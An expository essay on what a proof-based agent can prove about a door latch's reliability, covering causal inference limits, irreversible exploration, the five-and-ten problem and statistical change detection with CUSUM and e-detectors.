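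If the agent did not record the weather, at least two environments fit its data. In one, the weather causes the whole difference in failure rates and the oil does nothing. In the other, the weather is irrelevant and the oil cuts the failure rate from 9.1% to 1.9%. As long as the weather varies independently from trial to trial, every record of oilings and failures is equally probable in both environments. But an agent that always oils will see 5.5% of trials fail in the first environment and 1.9% in the second. If the agent's axioms permit both environments, it can't prove either figure.

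The range of possible effects is wide even if the agent knows all the probabilities in its record exactly. Half of the trials had oil, and 1.9% of those failed. The record doesn't show how the other half would have gone with oil, so always oiling could give a failure rate from 0.95% to 50.95%. By the same reasoning, never oiling could give a rate from 4.55% to 54.55%. The oil might therefore lower the failure rate by up to 53.6 percentage points or raise it by up to 46.4. This range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, however many trials the agent has recorded.

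### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. It describes a system with a structural causal model, which has a rule for calculating each variable from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. In the latch example, one rule determines whether the agent oils the latch, based on the weather, and another determines whether the latch opens, based on the weather and the oil. To model an intervention, one replaces the oiling rule with the constant "always oil" and leaves the other rules unchanged.

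Such a model answers questions at three layers, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged in a hierarchy:

- Association: how often does the latch fail in trials where the agent happened to oil it?
- Intervention: how often would it fail if the agent oiled it every time?
- Counterfactual: the latch stuck at trial 412 without oil, so would it have opened at that trial with oil?

The causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, the facts at a lower layer do not determine those at a higher one. "Almost every" means a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the first two layers, because every model has a counterpart with the same associations but different effects of interventions. The theorem holds even when the probabilities at the lower layer are known exactly,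 so more data of the same kind cannot determine the higher-layer facts.

In one example, 74% of the patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. Doctors prescribe the drug mainly for a symptom that appears only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease, and the drug helps only these patients. A treatment can also have an effect that doesn't show up as an association. In another example, half of the patients receive a treatment, half recover, and recovery is statistically independent of treatment. These data are consistent with a useless treatment, but also with one that would raise the recovery rate to 75% if everyone received it.

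Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference remains possible despite the theorem. The theorem means that causal conclusions require some prior causal knowledge, such as a graph that specifies which variables influence which. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those needed for associations. For a proof-based agent, these assumptions are environment axioms about what would happen under each of its possible actions, including the ones it didn't take.

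### Inferring causes from associations

Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed procedures that don't need a graph in advance and can work even when some confounders are unobserved. The procedures rely on the Markov assumption, that a variable is independent of everything it does not influence, given its direct causes, and the faithfulness assumption, that variables are never independent merely because several influences cancel out. If oiling and failures are unrelated in the data, these assumptions imply that the oil has no effect. If they are related, and the agent has no other variables to compare, the procedure returns "no conclusion".

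Suppose the oil adds 7.2 percentage points to the latch's failure rate in any weather. The latch fails in 8.2% of oiled trials on warm days and 17.2% on cold ones. Because the agent oils mostly on warm days, its record shows a 9.1% failure rate both with and without oil. The faithfulness assumption rules out this exact coincidence, but it allows an oil that adds 7.21 points. The two recorded rates would then differ by 0.01 points, and the agent would need more than 60 million trials with oil and as many without to detect the difference.

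Robins and colleagues prove that no better test can solve this problem. Under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, some tests are pointwise consistent, meaning that in every permitted environment the probability of a wrong conclusion approaches zero as data accumulate. But with an unobserved confounder, no test is uniformly consistent, meaning that no single sample size is large enough for every permitted environment in which the effect exceeds a given size. However many trials the agent runs, some permitted environment has a large effect that almost cancels out, so the data cannot reveal it. For the same reason, the agent cannot have valid confidence intervals that shrink towards the true effect.

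Like Gold's language learner, an agent with such a test will eventually reach the right answer but won't know when it has. After 2,000 trials, it still cannot attach an error probability to a causal claim, so it cannot include the claim in its error budget. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the $k$-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (Spirtes and Zhang, 2014) recovers a uniform guarantee with a stronger assumption that also limits how nearly influences may cancel. The agent would then need an axiom that specifies this limit.

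### What randomisation adds

It is simpler for an agent that can act to toss a coin before each trial and oil the bolt only if the coin lands heads. Oiling then no longer depends on the weather. On average, warm days are equally common in the oiled and unoiled trials, and so are full batteries, helpful caretakers and conditions the agent has never thought of. The difference between the failure rates therefore estimates the effect of the oil, and Robins and colleagues note that uniformly consistent tests exist again.

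The resulting claim can still be imprecise. Suppose each group has 1,000 trials and the latch fails 52 times with oil and 58 times without, so the failure rate is 0.6 percentage points lower with oil. The agent can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each group, allowing a 2.5% chance of error in each and 5% in total. Each failure rate then has a margin of about 4.7 points, and the difference has a margin of about 9.4. The oil might lower the failure rate by 10.0 points or raise it by 8.8, so the agent has not ruled out the 7.2-point benefit that appeared in its original record.

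If the agent applies the inequality directly to the difference, the margin shrinks to 6.1 points, which is just small enough to rule out that benefit. To reduce the margin to one point, the agent would need about 37,000 trials per group.

### What the experiment takes for granted

These calculations hold only if the coin is independent of everything else that affects the latch. If the agent's coin is a random-number routine that takes its starting value from the clock, and the building's heating runs on the same clock, oiling may again coincide with warmth. An environment that contains a copy of the routine, like Putnam's latch, can compute every toss in advance. Physical noise is a better source of randomness, but the agent needs another environment axiom to conclude that the noise is unconnected to the latch.

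The two groups must also start from comparable conditions, and no trial may affect a later one. A factory can come close to this by choosing 1,000 of 2,000 new latches at random, oiling those, and testing every latch once. An agent with a single latch can't, because oil applied for one trial stays on the bolt and affects later trials.

Suppose the oil cuts the latch's failure rate from 10% to 1%, and each application lasts for ten trials. A trial without fresh oil is then dry only if the agent also didn't oil the latch in the previous nine trials, which has a probability of 1 in 512. The latch therefore fails in 1% of the trials with fresh oil and 1.02% of those without, so the oil looks useless even though the agent randomised correctly.

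Longer blocks reduce this carry-over. The agent could toss the coin once per block of 100 trials and ignore the first ten trials in each. But each block may then count as only one observation, as with the latch that recalibrated every 50 trials. With ten blocks in each group, the margin on the difference would grow to about 61 percentage points.

The experiment's result is useful only if the conditions persist after it ends. An oil that works in summer may thicken in winter. The agent's plan may also create conditions that the experiment did not include. The agent oiled the bolt in about half of the trials. If it then oils the bolt every time, oil may build up and collect dust until the latch jams. Running more coin-toss trials would not have revealed this problem.

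Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, study agents that are never reset to their starting state. In the real world, such an agent will probably never meet exactly the same state twice. To learn from its past, it has to judge how similar the present state is to earlier ones and assume that what it learned carries over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization.

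An agent inside its environment can approximate an independent coin to randomise its trials. Comparable starting conditions are harder to get, because nothing resets the latch or the agent's memory between trials. Waiting or wiping the bolt may remove enough of the carry-over from earlier trials, but the agent needs an axiom about how much is enough. The experiment also can't test whether its findings will still hold after the last trial. Randomisation helps even less with a permanent change to the whole agent, such as a new planning program, because there is only one agent to assign and one of the two groups is always empty.

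### Actions that cannot be undone

Carry-over is worst when an action ends the experiment. Suppose a door leads to a room without a charger. If the latch sticks while the agent is inside, its battery runs out and nobody ever restarts it. After 1,000 safe visits, the zero-failure bound lets the agent claim with 95% confidence that the risk per visit is at most 0.30%. But if the risk is exactly 0.30%, the agent has a 95% chance of being lost before it completes the test. The two figures match because the test is convincing only to the extent that a more dangerous room would probably have ended it.

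Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a starker case in which one of two actions leads to the highest possible reward forever, the other leads to the lowest, and nothing the agent can observe beforehand indicates which is which. No agent can guarantee a good result. A cautious agent could first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some environment it considers possible, then choose optimistically among the rest. But here it would rule out both actions and have to reconsider them.

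They also warn against guarantees that only limit how many errors an agent makes. An agent that destroys itself makes no further errors, so it can satisfy such a guarantee.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best it could achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent in a trap can meet it by doing as well as possible there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, with probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to cause its own destruction. The theorem assumes that no agent can get near-maximal reward forever in the true environment.

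The proof is another use of two environments with the same record:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to enter the room without a charger, but does so only seven times in its whole history.
2. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth visit and then gives maximal reward forever.
3. The agent has the same record in both environments, so it never makes the eighth visit in the second one either. There it falls short of the best possible reward forever, which contradicts the requirement.
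4. The same argument applies to any finite number of visits and to any other computable course of action. The agent must therefore try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps recurring.
5. If each visit destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, it survives *k* visits with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero.

Much of reinforcement learning avoids this conclusion by assuming that the agent can reach any state from any other, and so can recover from any mistake. Cohen and colleagues object that algorithms built on this assumption may fail catastrophically when it is false.

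An agent that relies on a prior can decide to stop exploring. In one example, a safe action always pays 0.5. A second action either pays 0 up to some unknown step and 1 from then on, or pays 0 forever. The agent's prior gives each case a probability of one half, and the agent values each step's reward 10% less than the previous step's. At the start, trying the second action once has an expected value of 0.5875, which is better than 0.5. If the action still pays nothing at step 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent does better with the safe action. It may then miss the higher reward, a risk it accepts because of its prior.

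Other solutions use outside help. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself but sometimes lets a mentor choose the action, more often when it expects to learn more. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but someone has to trust it not to cause the disasters that exploration could.

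Plaut and colleagues prove a similar result for environments with infinitely many states and irreversible errors. If the agent can ask a mentor for help and can generalize locally, then under standard technical assumptions, both its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks for help approach zero.

When errors are fatal, an agent can have a low average risk and still probably be destroyed. If it runs a 1% risk of destruction at each of its first 100 steps and none afterwards, its average risk per step approaches zero over time, but it has a 63% chance of being destroyed. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore guarantees that the total chance of catastrophe approaches zero.

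Without a mentor, an agent can still decline to act. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that can abstain for a reward of zero or act for a reward that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. His algorithm explores only where an error can't be catastrophic, which roughly means on inputs close enough to familiar ones. He proves that if every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to discover where acting would earn a positive reward.

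### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may be unable to reason properly about an action even if it knows everything about its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this to the agent being part of the world it reasons about. Someone playing a video game can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and consider each press in turn. An agent whose model includes itself can't do this as easily, because the model already determines which action the agent will take.

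In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent that can prove it will not send the command to open a latch can therefore prove both "if I send the command, the latch opens" and "if I send the command, the building collapses". Both theorems are correct, but neither helps the agent decide whether to send the command.

The standard example is an agent that can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its universe, which pays out the amount the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof that taking the five leads to one amount and taking the ten leads to a smaller one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though no such proof should exist.

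The derivation uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S", it can prove S. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent's search then finds a suitable proof, so the agent takes the five.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of S has a false premise and is true as well.
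4. Hence, if S is provable, S is true. The agent's system can carry out this reasoning about the agent's program.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The axioms are true and the proof is valid. The agent goes wrong when it treats "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 0" as a forecast. Since it never takes the ten, it never observes anything that could correct the mistake.

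The usual form of Löb's theorem applies to proofs of any length, but a real agent has to stop searching for proofs at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for systems with limited memory and processing speed, so limiting the search does not by itself remove the problem.

One repair is to let the agent act on the first proof it finds that either action is better. If it checks short proofs first, it will quickly prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10. But *Embedded Agency* points out that spurious proofs can also be short, and hardly get longer as the universe becomes harder to predict. Proofs that work through a complicated universe do get longer, so the agent may find a spurious one first. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, an online post and discussion, raises the same objection.

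Another repair is the "chicken rule", which *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* describes as taking the ten upon proving that one will take the five. In its general form, the agent takes any action it proves it won't take. A sound system can then never prove that the agent won't take an action, because the agent would respond to the proof by taking it. The derivation above now fails at its first step. Even if S is provable, the agent might prove, before acting on S, that it won't take the ten, and the rule would make it take the ten. To exclude this, the system would have to prove its own consistency.

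The chicken rule can distort the agent's predictions about an action it is going to reject. The only cases its logic leaves open in which it takes that action may be those where the rule has been triggered. In those cases its system has proved something false, so they are a poor basis for predicting what would happen if the agent took the action in the ordinary way.

According to a commenter in *A simple approach to 5-and-10*, later designs did without the rule. They use provability logic, a formal logic of what a system can prove, in which a program can settle every question. Such an agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. For an outcome of 10, it might first look for a proof of "if I take the five, I get 10". If it found one, it would take the five and get 5, making the theorem false, so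 a sound system has no such proof. The agent then proves "if I take the ten, I get 10" and takes the ten. For a latch, however, it can't prove that an action leads to a particular outcome without strong axioms about the environment.

Uncertainty about its own behaviour does not necessarily help the agent. To calculate the expected result of an action, the agent averages over the cases in which it takes that action, which involves dividing by their probability. If it is certain that it won't take the action, it divides by zero. A small probability makes the calculation possible, but the answer may still be absurd. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore associates the right path with all the consequences of being damaged, so it keeps going left.

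The agent can instead force itself to take every action now and then, at moments it must not be able to predict. This strategy, called epsilon-exploration, is a randomised experiment. Over many similar decisions, it can show the agent the effects of actions it would otherwise reject. But an action may have different effects when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it as a policy. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's program. The interviewer might overlook a theft that happens once by chance, but would not hire an applicant who steals as a rule.

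Forced exploration also makes the agent try actions that cannot be undone. Suppose the agent enters the room without a charger once every 1,000 decisions, purely to learn what happens there, and each visit has a 1% chance of permanently disabling it. The agent will survive for about 100,000 decisions on average.

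## Detecting that the environment has changed

Suppose somebody slams the door after trial 1,000 and bends the bolt, so the latch fails on every later command. The agent's record still contains 1,000 openings, and the bound of 0.30% still follows from them, but the bound applies only to the latch as it was before the damage.

### Persistence axioms

To apply a bound from past trials to a later one, the agent needs a persistence axiom, which limits how far the latch can change in between. The i.i.d. axiom contains the strictest one, because it gives every past and future trial the same chance of failure. Without any persistence axiom, the two-environments argument also rules out useful claims about probabilities:

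1. One latch fails once in 10,000 trials forever. Another behaves identically through trial 1,000 and fails on every command after that.
2. Every possible record of 1,000 trials has the same probability with both latches.
3. Any procedure that turns such a record into a claim about trial 1,001 therefore makes that claim equally often for both.
4. The steady latch has a 90% chance of opening 1,000 times in a row, after which the agent claims a failure rate of at most 0.30%. If the agent means trial 1,001, it makes a false claim about the other latch 90% of the time.

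A better procedure can't avoid this, because any procedure that rarely produces false claims about the changing latch also rarely produces true ones about the steady latch. A longer record doesn't help either.

Weaker persistence axioms can still be useful. Suppose the failure rate may jump to any value, but the chance of a jump before any given trial is at most 1 in 100,000. Over 1,001 trials, the chance of at least one jump is at most about 1%. By the union bound, the agent can claim that the failure rate at trial 1,001 is at most 0.30%, with an error probability of about 6% instead of 5%. Over 100,000 trials, the chance of a jump could be 63%, so the agent would have to discard most of its old data.

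Experience can't replace such an axiom, for the reason Hume gave. An agent that has seen two jumps in ten years can infer a limit on next year's jumps only if it assumes that their frequency will stay the same. The axiom must also specify what stays the same, as Goodman's "grue" shows. For example, the failure rate in wet weather might stay the same while the overall failure rate rises because it rains more.

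### The CUSUM procedure

The agent can't rule out future changes to its environment, but it can check its data for signs that a change has already happened. The statistician E. S. Page proposed the best-known method, the cumulative sum procedure (CUSUM), in 1954. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) describes it in a survey of later work by the mathematician Gary Lorden. The basic form requires the agent to know the old failure rate, say 0.1%, and to choose a new rate to detect, say 1%.

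1. The agent gives each trial a score, the natural logarithm of the result's probability at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate. A failure is ten times as likely at the new rate, so it scores ln 10, or about 2.303. An opening is slightly less likely, so it scores about −0.009.
2. It adds each score to a running total that starts at zero.
3. Whenever the total would fall below zero, the agent sets it to zero.
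4. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold.

After a long run of openings, the total is zero. A failure raises it to 2.30, the next 100 openings lower it to 1.40, and another failure raises it to 3.70. About 254 openings cancel one failure. The total tends to fall at the old rate and rises by an average of 0.014 per trial at the new one.

The third step keeps the latch's past reliability from hiding a later problem. Without it, 10,000 openings would bring the total to about −90, and the latch would have to fail about 40 times to return it to zero. The step also saves the agent from having to guess when the change happened, because the total equals the strongest evidence for a change at any single point in the record.

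Even if nothing changes, chance failures will eventually trigger an alarm. Page measured this risk by the average number of trials before a false alarm, now called the average run length. Lorden proved that a threshold of ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. For an average of at least a million trials before a false alarm, a threshold of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, is enough, and six failures in a row will reach it.

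### Lorden's trade-off

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the detection of real changes. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, found the best possible exchange between the two when false alarms are very rare. He measured delay by its average in the worst case, over all times when the change might happen and all records that might precede it. The smallest achievable delay is approximately

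ln γ / D

where γ is the average run length and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. This divergence is the average score of one trial after the change. For a latch whose failure rate moves from *p* to *q*, it is

D = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is zero if the two rates are equal and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat, a measure of evidence based on natural logarithms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula by comparing the D nats that each observation supplies on average with the ln γ nats that the detector needs before it may stop. It estimates that an observer gains about 3.5 nats per token (a word or part of a word) once a language model starts to make things up. The latch supplies about 1/250 as much per trial when its rate rises from 0.1% to 1%.

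With one false alarm per million trials, the formula gives these delays:

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Nats per trial | Delay in trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 6.9 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.014 | about 980 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0067 | about 2,050 |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.0000048 | about 2.85 million |

In the first case, the agent raises an alarm after two failures in a row. At the old rate, this happens by chance about once in a million trials. A drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about twice as long to detect as the reverse change, because the agent has to notice that failures are missing.

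The last row shows where the formula stops being accurate. A device that raised an alarm every million trials, whatever the latch did, would have the same false alarm rate, and its delay would never exceed a million trials. The formula becomes exact only as γ grows without limit, and for moderate γ the threshold of 13.8 is too high. For a rise to 1%, it gives roughly one false alarm in 300 million trials. If the agent tuned the threshold to give one false alarm per million trials, it would detect that rise after about 580 trials and a rise to 0.11% after about 250,000, so the smaller change would still take hundreds of times longer to detect.

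Because of the logarithm in the formula, reducing false alarms from one per million trials to one per billion lengthens the delay by only half. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, but calls the criterion pessimistic because it assumes the worst possible observations before the change. For the latch, the worst observations are those that leave the total at zero just when the failure rate rises.

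An agent that doesn't know the old rate has to wait longer to detect a change. After 1,000 openings it knows only that the rate is probably at most 0.30%. It can run CUSUM as if the old rate were exactly 0.30%, which also limits false alarms for every lower rate. By Lorden's formula, a rise to 1% then takes about 2,730 trials to detect instead of 980. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) studies this approach in general, using a CUSUM test for the least favourable pair of distributions that the axioms permit. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* (Mei, 2006) considers the reverse problem, in which the designer fixes the acceptable delay and makes false alarms as rare as possible.

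### Slow drift

CUSUM is designed to detect a jump, but a latch may also wear gradually. Suppose the agent has a persistence axiom that the failure rate moves by at most 0.001 percentage points from one trial to the next. The rate could rise from 0.1% to 1% in 900 trials, so the agent can't simply wait for CUSUM to detect the rise.

Instead, the agent can estimate the current rate from its most recent trials. If it uses the last *w* trials, its estimate has two sources of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observed share of failures is below the average rate in the window by at most √(ln 20/(2*w*)), with 95% confidence. The rate at the next trial can also exceed that average by up to 0.00001 × (*w* + 1)/2, because the trials in the window lie on average (*w* + 1)/2 steps in the past. A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the drift error:

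| Trials in the window | Sampling error (percentage points) | Drift error (percentage points) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 0.05 | 12.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 2,500 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The best window is about 2,500 trials, which gives a total error of about 3.7 points. An agent with ten million trials on record cannot do better under this bound, because the additional trials are too old. To halve the error, the designer would need to justify an axiom that allows only one eighth of the drift.

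Hoeffding's inequality is loose for a latch that never fails, but a better calculation doesn't remove the limit. Suppose the failure rate was zero until 774 trials ago and has since risen by the maximum amount each trial, to 0.77%. The latch still has about a 5% chance of a perfect record, however long that record is. So with a perfect record, the agent can claim with 95% confidence that the rate at the next trial is at most 0.77%, and older data can't lower this figure. The door check is worth deleting only if the rate is below 0.5%. However many openings the agent has recorded, it would need an axiom that limits the drift to about 0.000004 per trial to prove that.

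The bound also becomes outdated as the door wears. If the door gets 1,000 trials' worth of wear while the agent isn't using it, the agent has to add a percentage point to the bound.

### When the source has a long memory

The methods so far assume that the agent can describe the latch's old behaviour with a failure rate. If the latch has a memory, a long run of failures may be part of its normal behaviour. Ryabko (2008), in *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, proves that in some such cases no procedure can tell whether the latch has changed, even with unlimited data.

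Ryabko considers two independent series of yes-or-no observations and asks whether they come from the same kind of source. For i.i.d. observations, there are procedures whose probability of a wrong answer approaches zero as the series grow. No procedure achieves this for the class of B-processes, which are the processes that Markov chains with finite memory can approximate as closely as desired. The proof supposes that a successful procedure exists and builds a source that defeats it. Applied to latches, it works roughly like this:

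1. Two latches that always open are of the same type. After some number of trials, the procedure must therefore almost always answer "same".
2. Each latch has a hidden counter that goes up by one or returns to zero at random. Type A always opens. Type B fails whenever its counter is above a certain level, which is so high that the counter can't reach it from zero before the procedure has answered "same".
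3. Types A and B are different, so after more trials the procedure must almost always answer "different" when it compares them.
4. Type C combines the two. When its counter passes the level, it chooses at random to behave like A or like B, and it keeps to this choice until the counter reaches a much higher level. Two latches of type C make different choices half the time. The procedure then answers "different" about half the time, although both latches are of the same type.
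5. The procedure must eventually return to "same" for two latches of type C. Ryabko then repeats the construction with longer and longer memories. In the limit, this produces a single type for which the procedure's answers never settle.

By the same argument, no procedure can reliably decide even whether two such sources have the same distribution for a single observation, as *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* points out. So the agent can't reliably decide whether the latches' long-run failure rates are equal.

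Some related problems can be solved. For B-processes, the agent can estimate how far apart two sources are, with an error that shrinks to zero in the long run. It may therefore learn that two latches differ very little, without ever being able to decide whether the difference is zero. For the wider class of stationary ergodic processes, Ryabko cites methods that estimate when a change happened, provided there was one. The agent needs a stronger axiom, such as a limit on how long the latch's memory lasts, to decide whether a change happened at all.

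### E-detectors

An agent doesn't need to assume independent trials if it can put an upper limit on the failure rate before a change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) builds on the imaginary bets behind anytime-valid tests. Because the agent doesn't know when a change might happen, a new imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 before every trial and bets from then on that the latch has become worse. The agent adds up the wealth of all the gamblers so far.

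If nothing has changed, no gambler can expect a profit, so whenever the agent stops, the average total wealth is at most the average number of trials up to that point. Shin and colleagues call any non-negative quantity with this property an e-detector. This property limits false alarms. If the agent raises an alarm when the total reaches one million, the total at the alarm is at least one million, so the average number of trials up to a false alarm is also at least one million.

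For the latch, the agent can update the total by adding 1 for the new gambler, then multiplying by 10 after a failure or by 0.991 after an opening. During a long run of openings, the total levels off at 110. Four failures in a row then raise it to 1,111,110 and trigger the alarm. If the agent instead tracks only the richest gambler's wealth, it gets a version of CUSUM, which needs six failures in a row to reach the same threshold.

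The false-alarm guarantee requires only the axiom that, until the change, each trial has at most a 0.1% probability of failing, whatever happened in earlier trials. The failure rate may vary below that limit and depend on earlier trials. If the agent doesn't know how bad the latch will become, it can average several e-detectors. With ten detectors, each for a different possible new rate, one has to reach ten million to trigger the alarm by itself. By Lorden's formula, this increases the delay in detecting a rise to 1% from about 980 trials to about 1,150.

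Shin and colleagues applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers, an American basketball team. They assumed only that the point difference in any game was at most 80 and that the team initially lost by at least one point on average. They set the threshold to allow no more than one false alarm per 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The detector reported an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

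A long average run length alone is a weak guarantee. Suppose a detector tosses a coin at the first trial and raises an alarm immediately if it lands heads, but otherwise waits two million trials before raising one. Its average run length is about a million, yet it has a 50% chance of giving a false alarm at the first trial. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors cannot behave this way. With a threshold of *b*, the probability of a false alarm by trial *t* is at most *t*/*b*. If the threshold is one million, the probability of a false alarm by trial 10,000 is at most 1%.

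The limit also holds if the agent uses the data to decide when to stop monitoring, with the average stopping time replacing *t*. Ramdas also proves the converse, that every alarm rule with this stronger property is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. A designer who wants this property therefore loses nothing by considering only e-detectors.

### When the old and new behaviour are both unknown

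An agent with a new latch may not know any upper limit on the latch's normal failure rate. Saha and Ramdas (2026) cover this case in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. For each distribution the latch might have had from the start, they set up a separate group of gamblers who bet against it. The agent raises an alarm only when even the poorest group's total wealth is above the threshold, because the data then count strongly against every explanation without a change. The main version assumes i.i.d. observations before and after the change, but they also give a version for two-state Markov chains.

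The method needs enough observations of the old behaviour. If the latch changes before its first trial, the agent can't distinguish it from a latch that always worked that way. A change soon after that is almost as difficult to detect. Suppose a latch opens ten times, then fails half the time. A latch that always failed half the time would open on its first ten trials with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The evidence for a change from perfect reliability over a constant 50% rate therefore never exceeds 1,024 to 1, however many trials follow. Saha and Ramdas prove that if the change comes late enough, the detection delay has the same form as in Lorden's formula.

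A designer might prefer to limit the probability of ever giving a false alarm, rather than allow one every million trials. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) does this for the calibration of a deployed model, with a single anytime-valid series of bets. To cover every possible time of change, the agent can divide a starting wealth of 1 among the gamblers.

However, later changes take longer to detect. Suppose the gambler who arrives at trial *k* starts with 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), and the total false-alarm probability is 5%. A rise from 0.1% to 1% takes about 1,200 trials to detect if it happens at trial 1,000, and about 2,200 if it happens at trial one million.

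If the old behaviour is unknown, such a detector might never raise an alarm after the change. Suppose the latch's failure rate rises to 1% at trial 1,000 and stays there. A second latch that has always failed 1% of the time is also permitted. It never changes, so the detector must have at least a 95% chance of never raising an alarm for it. The two latches differ only in their first 1,000 trials, and each could have produced the other's record. Saha and Ramdas conclude that the detector has a positive probability of never raising an alarm after the first latch changes, so its average delay is infinite. They instead prove that the delay is short with high probability.

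### Changes that the agent causes

Using the latch wears it out, so the agent's tests may cause the change they are meant to detect. The agent may also change the latch by acting on what it has learned. If it deletes the door check and drives through faster, the door may shake more and loosen the bolt. The data from the 1,000 openings would then describe conditions that no longer exist.

Such a change depends on the earlier data, because the agent deletes the check only after a good record. Shin and colleagues allow for this by letting an opponent watch all the observations and decide at each step whether to start the change and what the new behaviour will be. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, because it concerns only what happens if nothing changes. Their results about detection delay generally assume that the observations after the change are independent of the earlier ones.

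An opponent who knows the detector can also avoid it. Suppose the opponent makes a latch start failing on every 256th command. This raises its failure rate from 0.1% to 0.39%, but the 255 openings between failures always bring the CUSUM total back to zero, so the total never exceeds 2.31 and the agent never raises an alarm.

Changes that the agent makes itself are easier to detect, because it knows when they happen. If it installs a new motor routine after trial 5,000, it can start a single bet then instead of a new one before every trial. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, it can raise an alarm once its wealth reaches only 20. By the same approximation as before, it would detect a rise from 0.1% to 1% after about 210 trials.

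### Changes that the agent does not observe

Lorden's formula uses the distribution of what the agent records, which may stay the same when the latch changes. If the sensor detects only the motor and the bolt shears off, the agent records "open" as before. The divergence between the old and new distributions is then zero, and any detector is as likely to raise an alarm as it would be if the bolt were intact. To detect the change, the agent needs a different kind of observation, such as a camera image or the force required to push the door.

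The agent's own decisions can have the same effect. If it deletes the door check to save time, it also loses the check's reports and may learn of a fault only by hitting the door. It could keep the check on one passage in 100, chosen at random. But it needs 980 observations to detect a rise in the failure rate to 1%, and collecting them would then take about 98,000 passages. At the new rate, the latch would fail on about 980 of those passages.

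### What the agent can prove after an alarm

Suppose an e-detector with a threshold of one million raises an alarm at trial 20,000. The agent can prove that the detector's total reached the threshold and that, without a change, the probability of an alarm by trial 20,000 is at most 2%. But it can't prove that the latch has changed, because an unchanged latch can produce the same record.

To calculate how likely an alarm is to reflect a real change, the agent needs to know how often latches change. Suppose false alarms come once per million trials, real changes come once per 100,000, and the agent finds and repairs each fault after an alarm. Then about ten alarms in eleven are real. If real changes come only once per ten million trials, about ten alarms in eleven are false.

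If the designer writes the persistence axiom as "the failure rate never exceeds 0.1%", that statement remains a theorem after the alarm, and the agent can still use it to justify deleting the door check. The designer can instead make the assumption a premise of a conditional, as in "if the failure rate has not risen above 0.1%, the deletion saves time". A rule can then forbid the agent from relying on that premise after an alarm.

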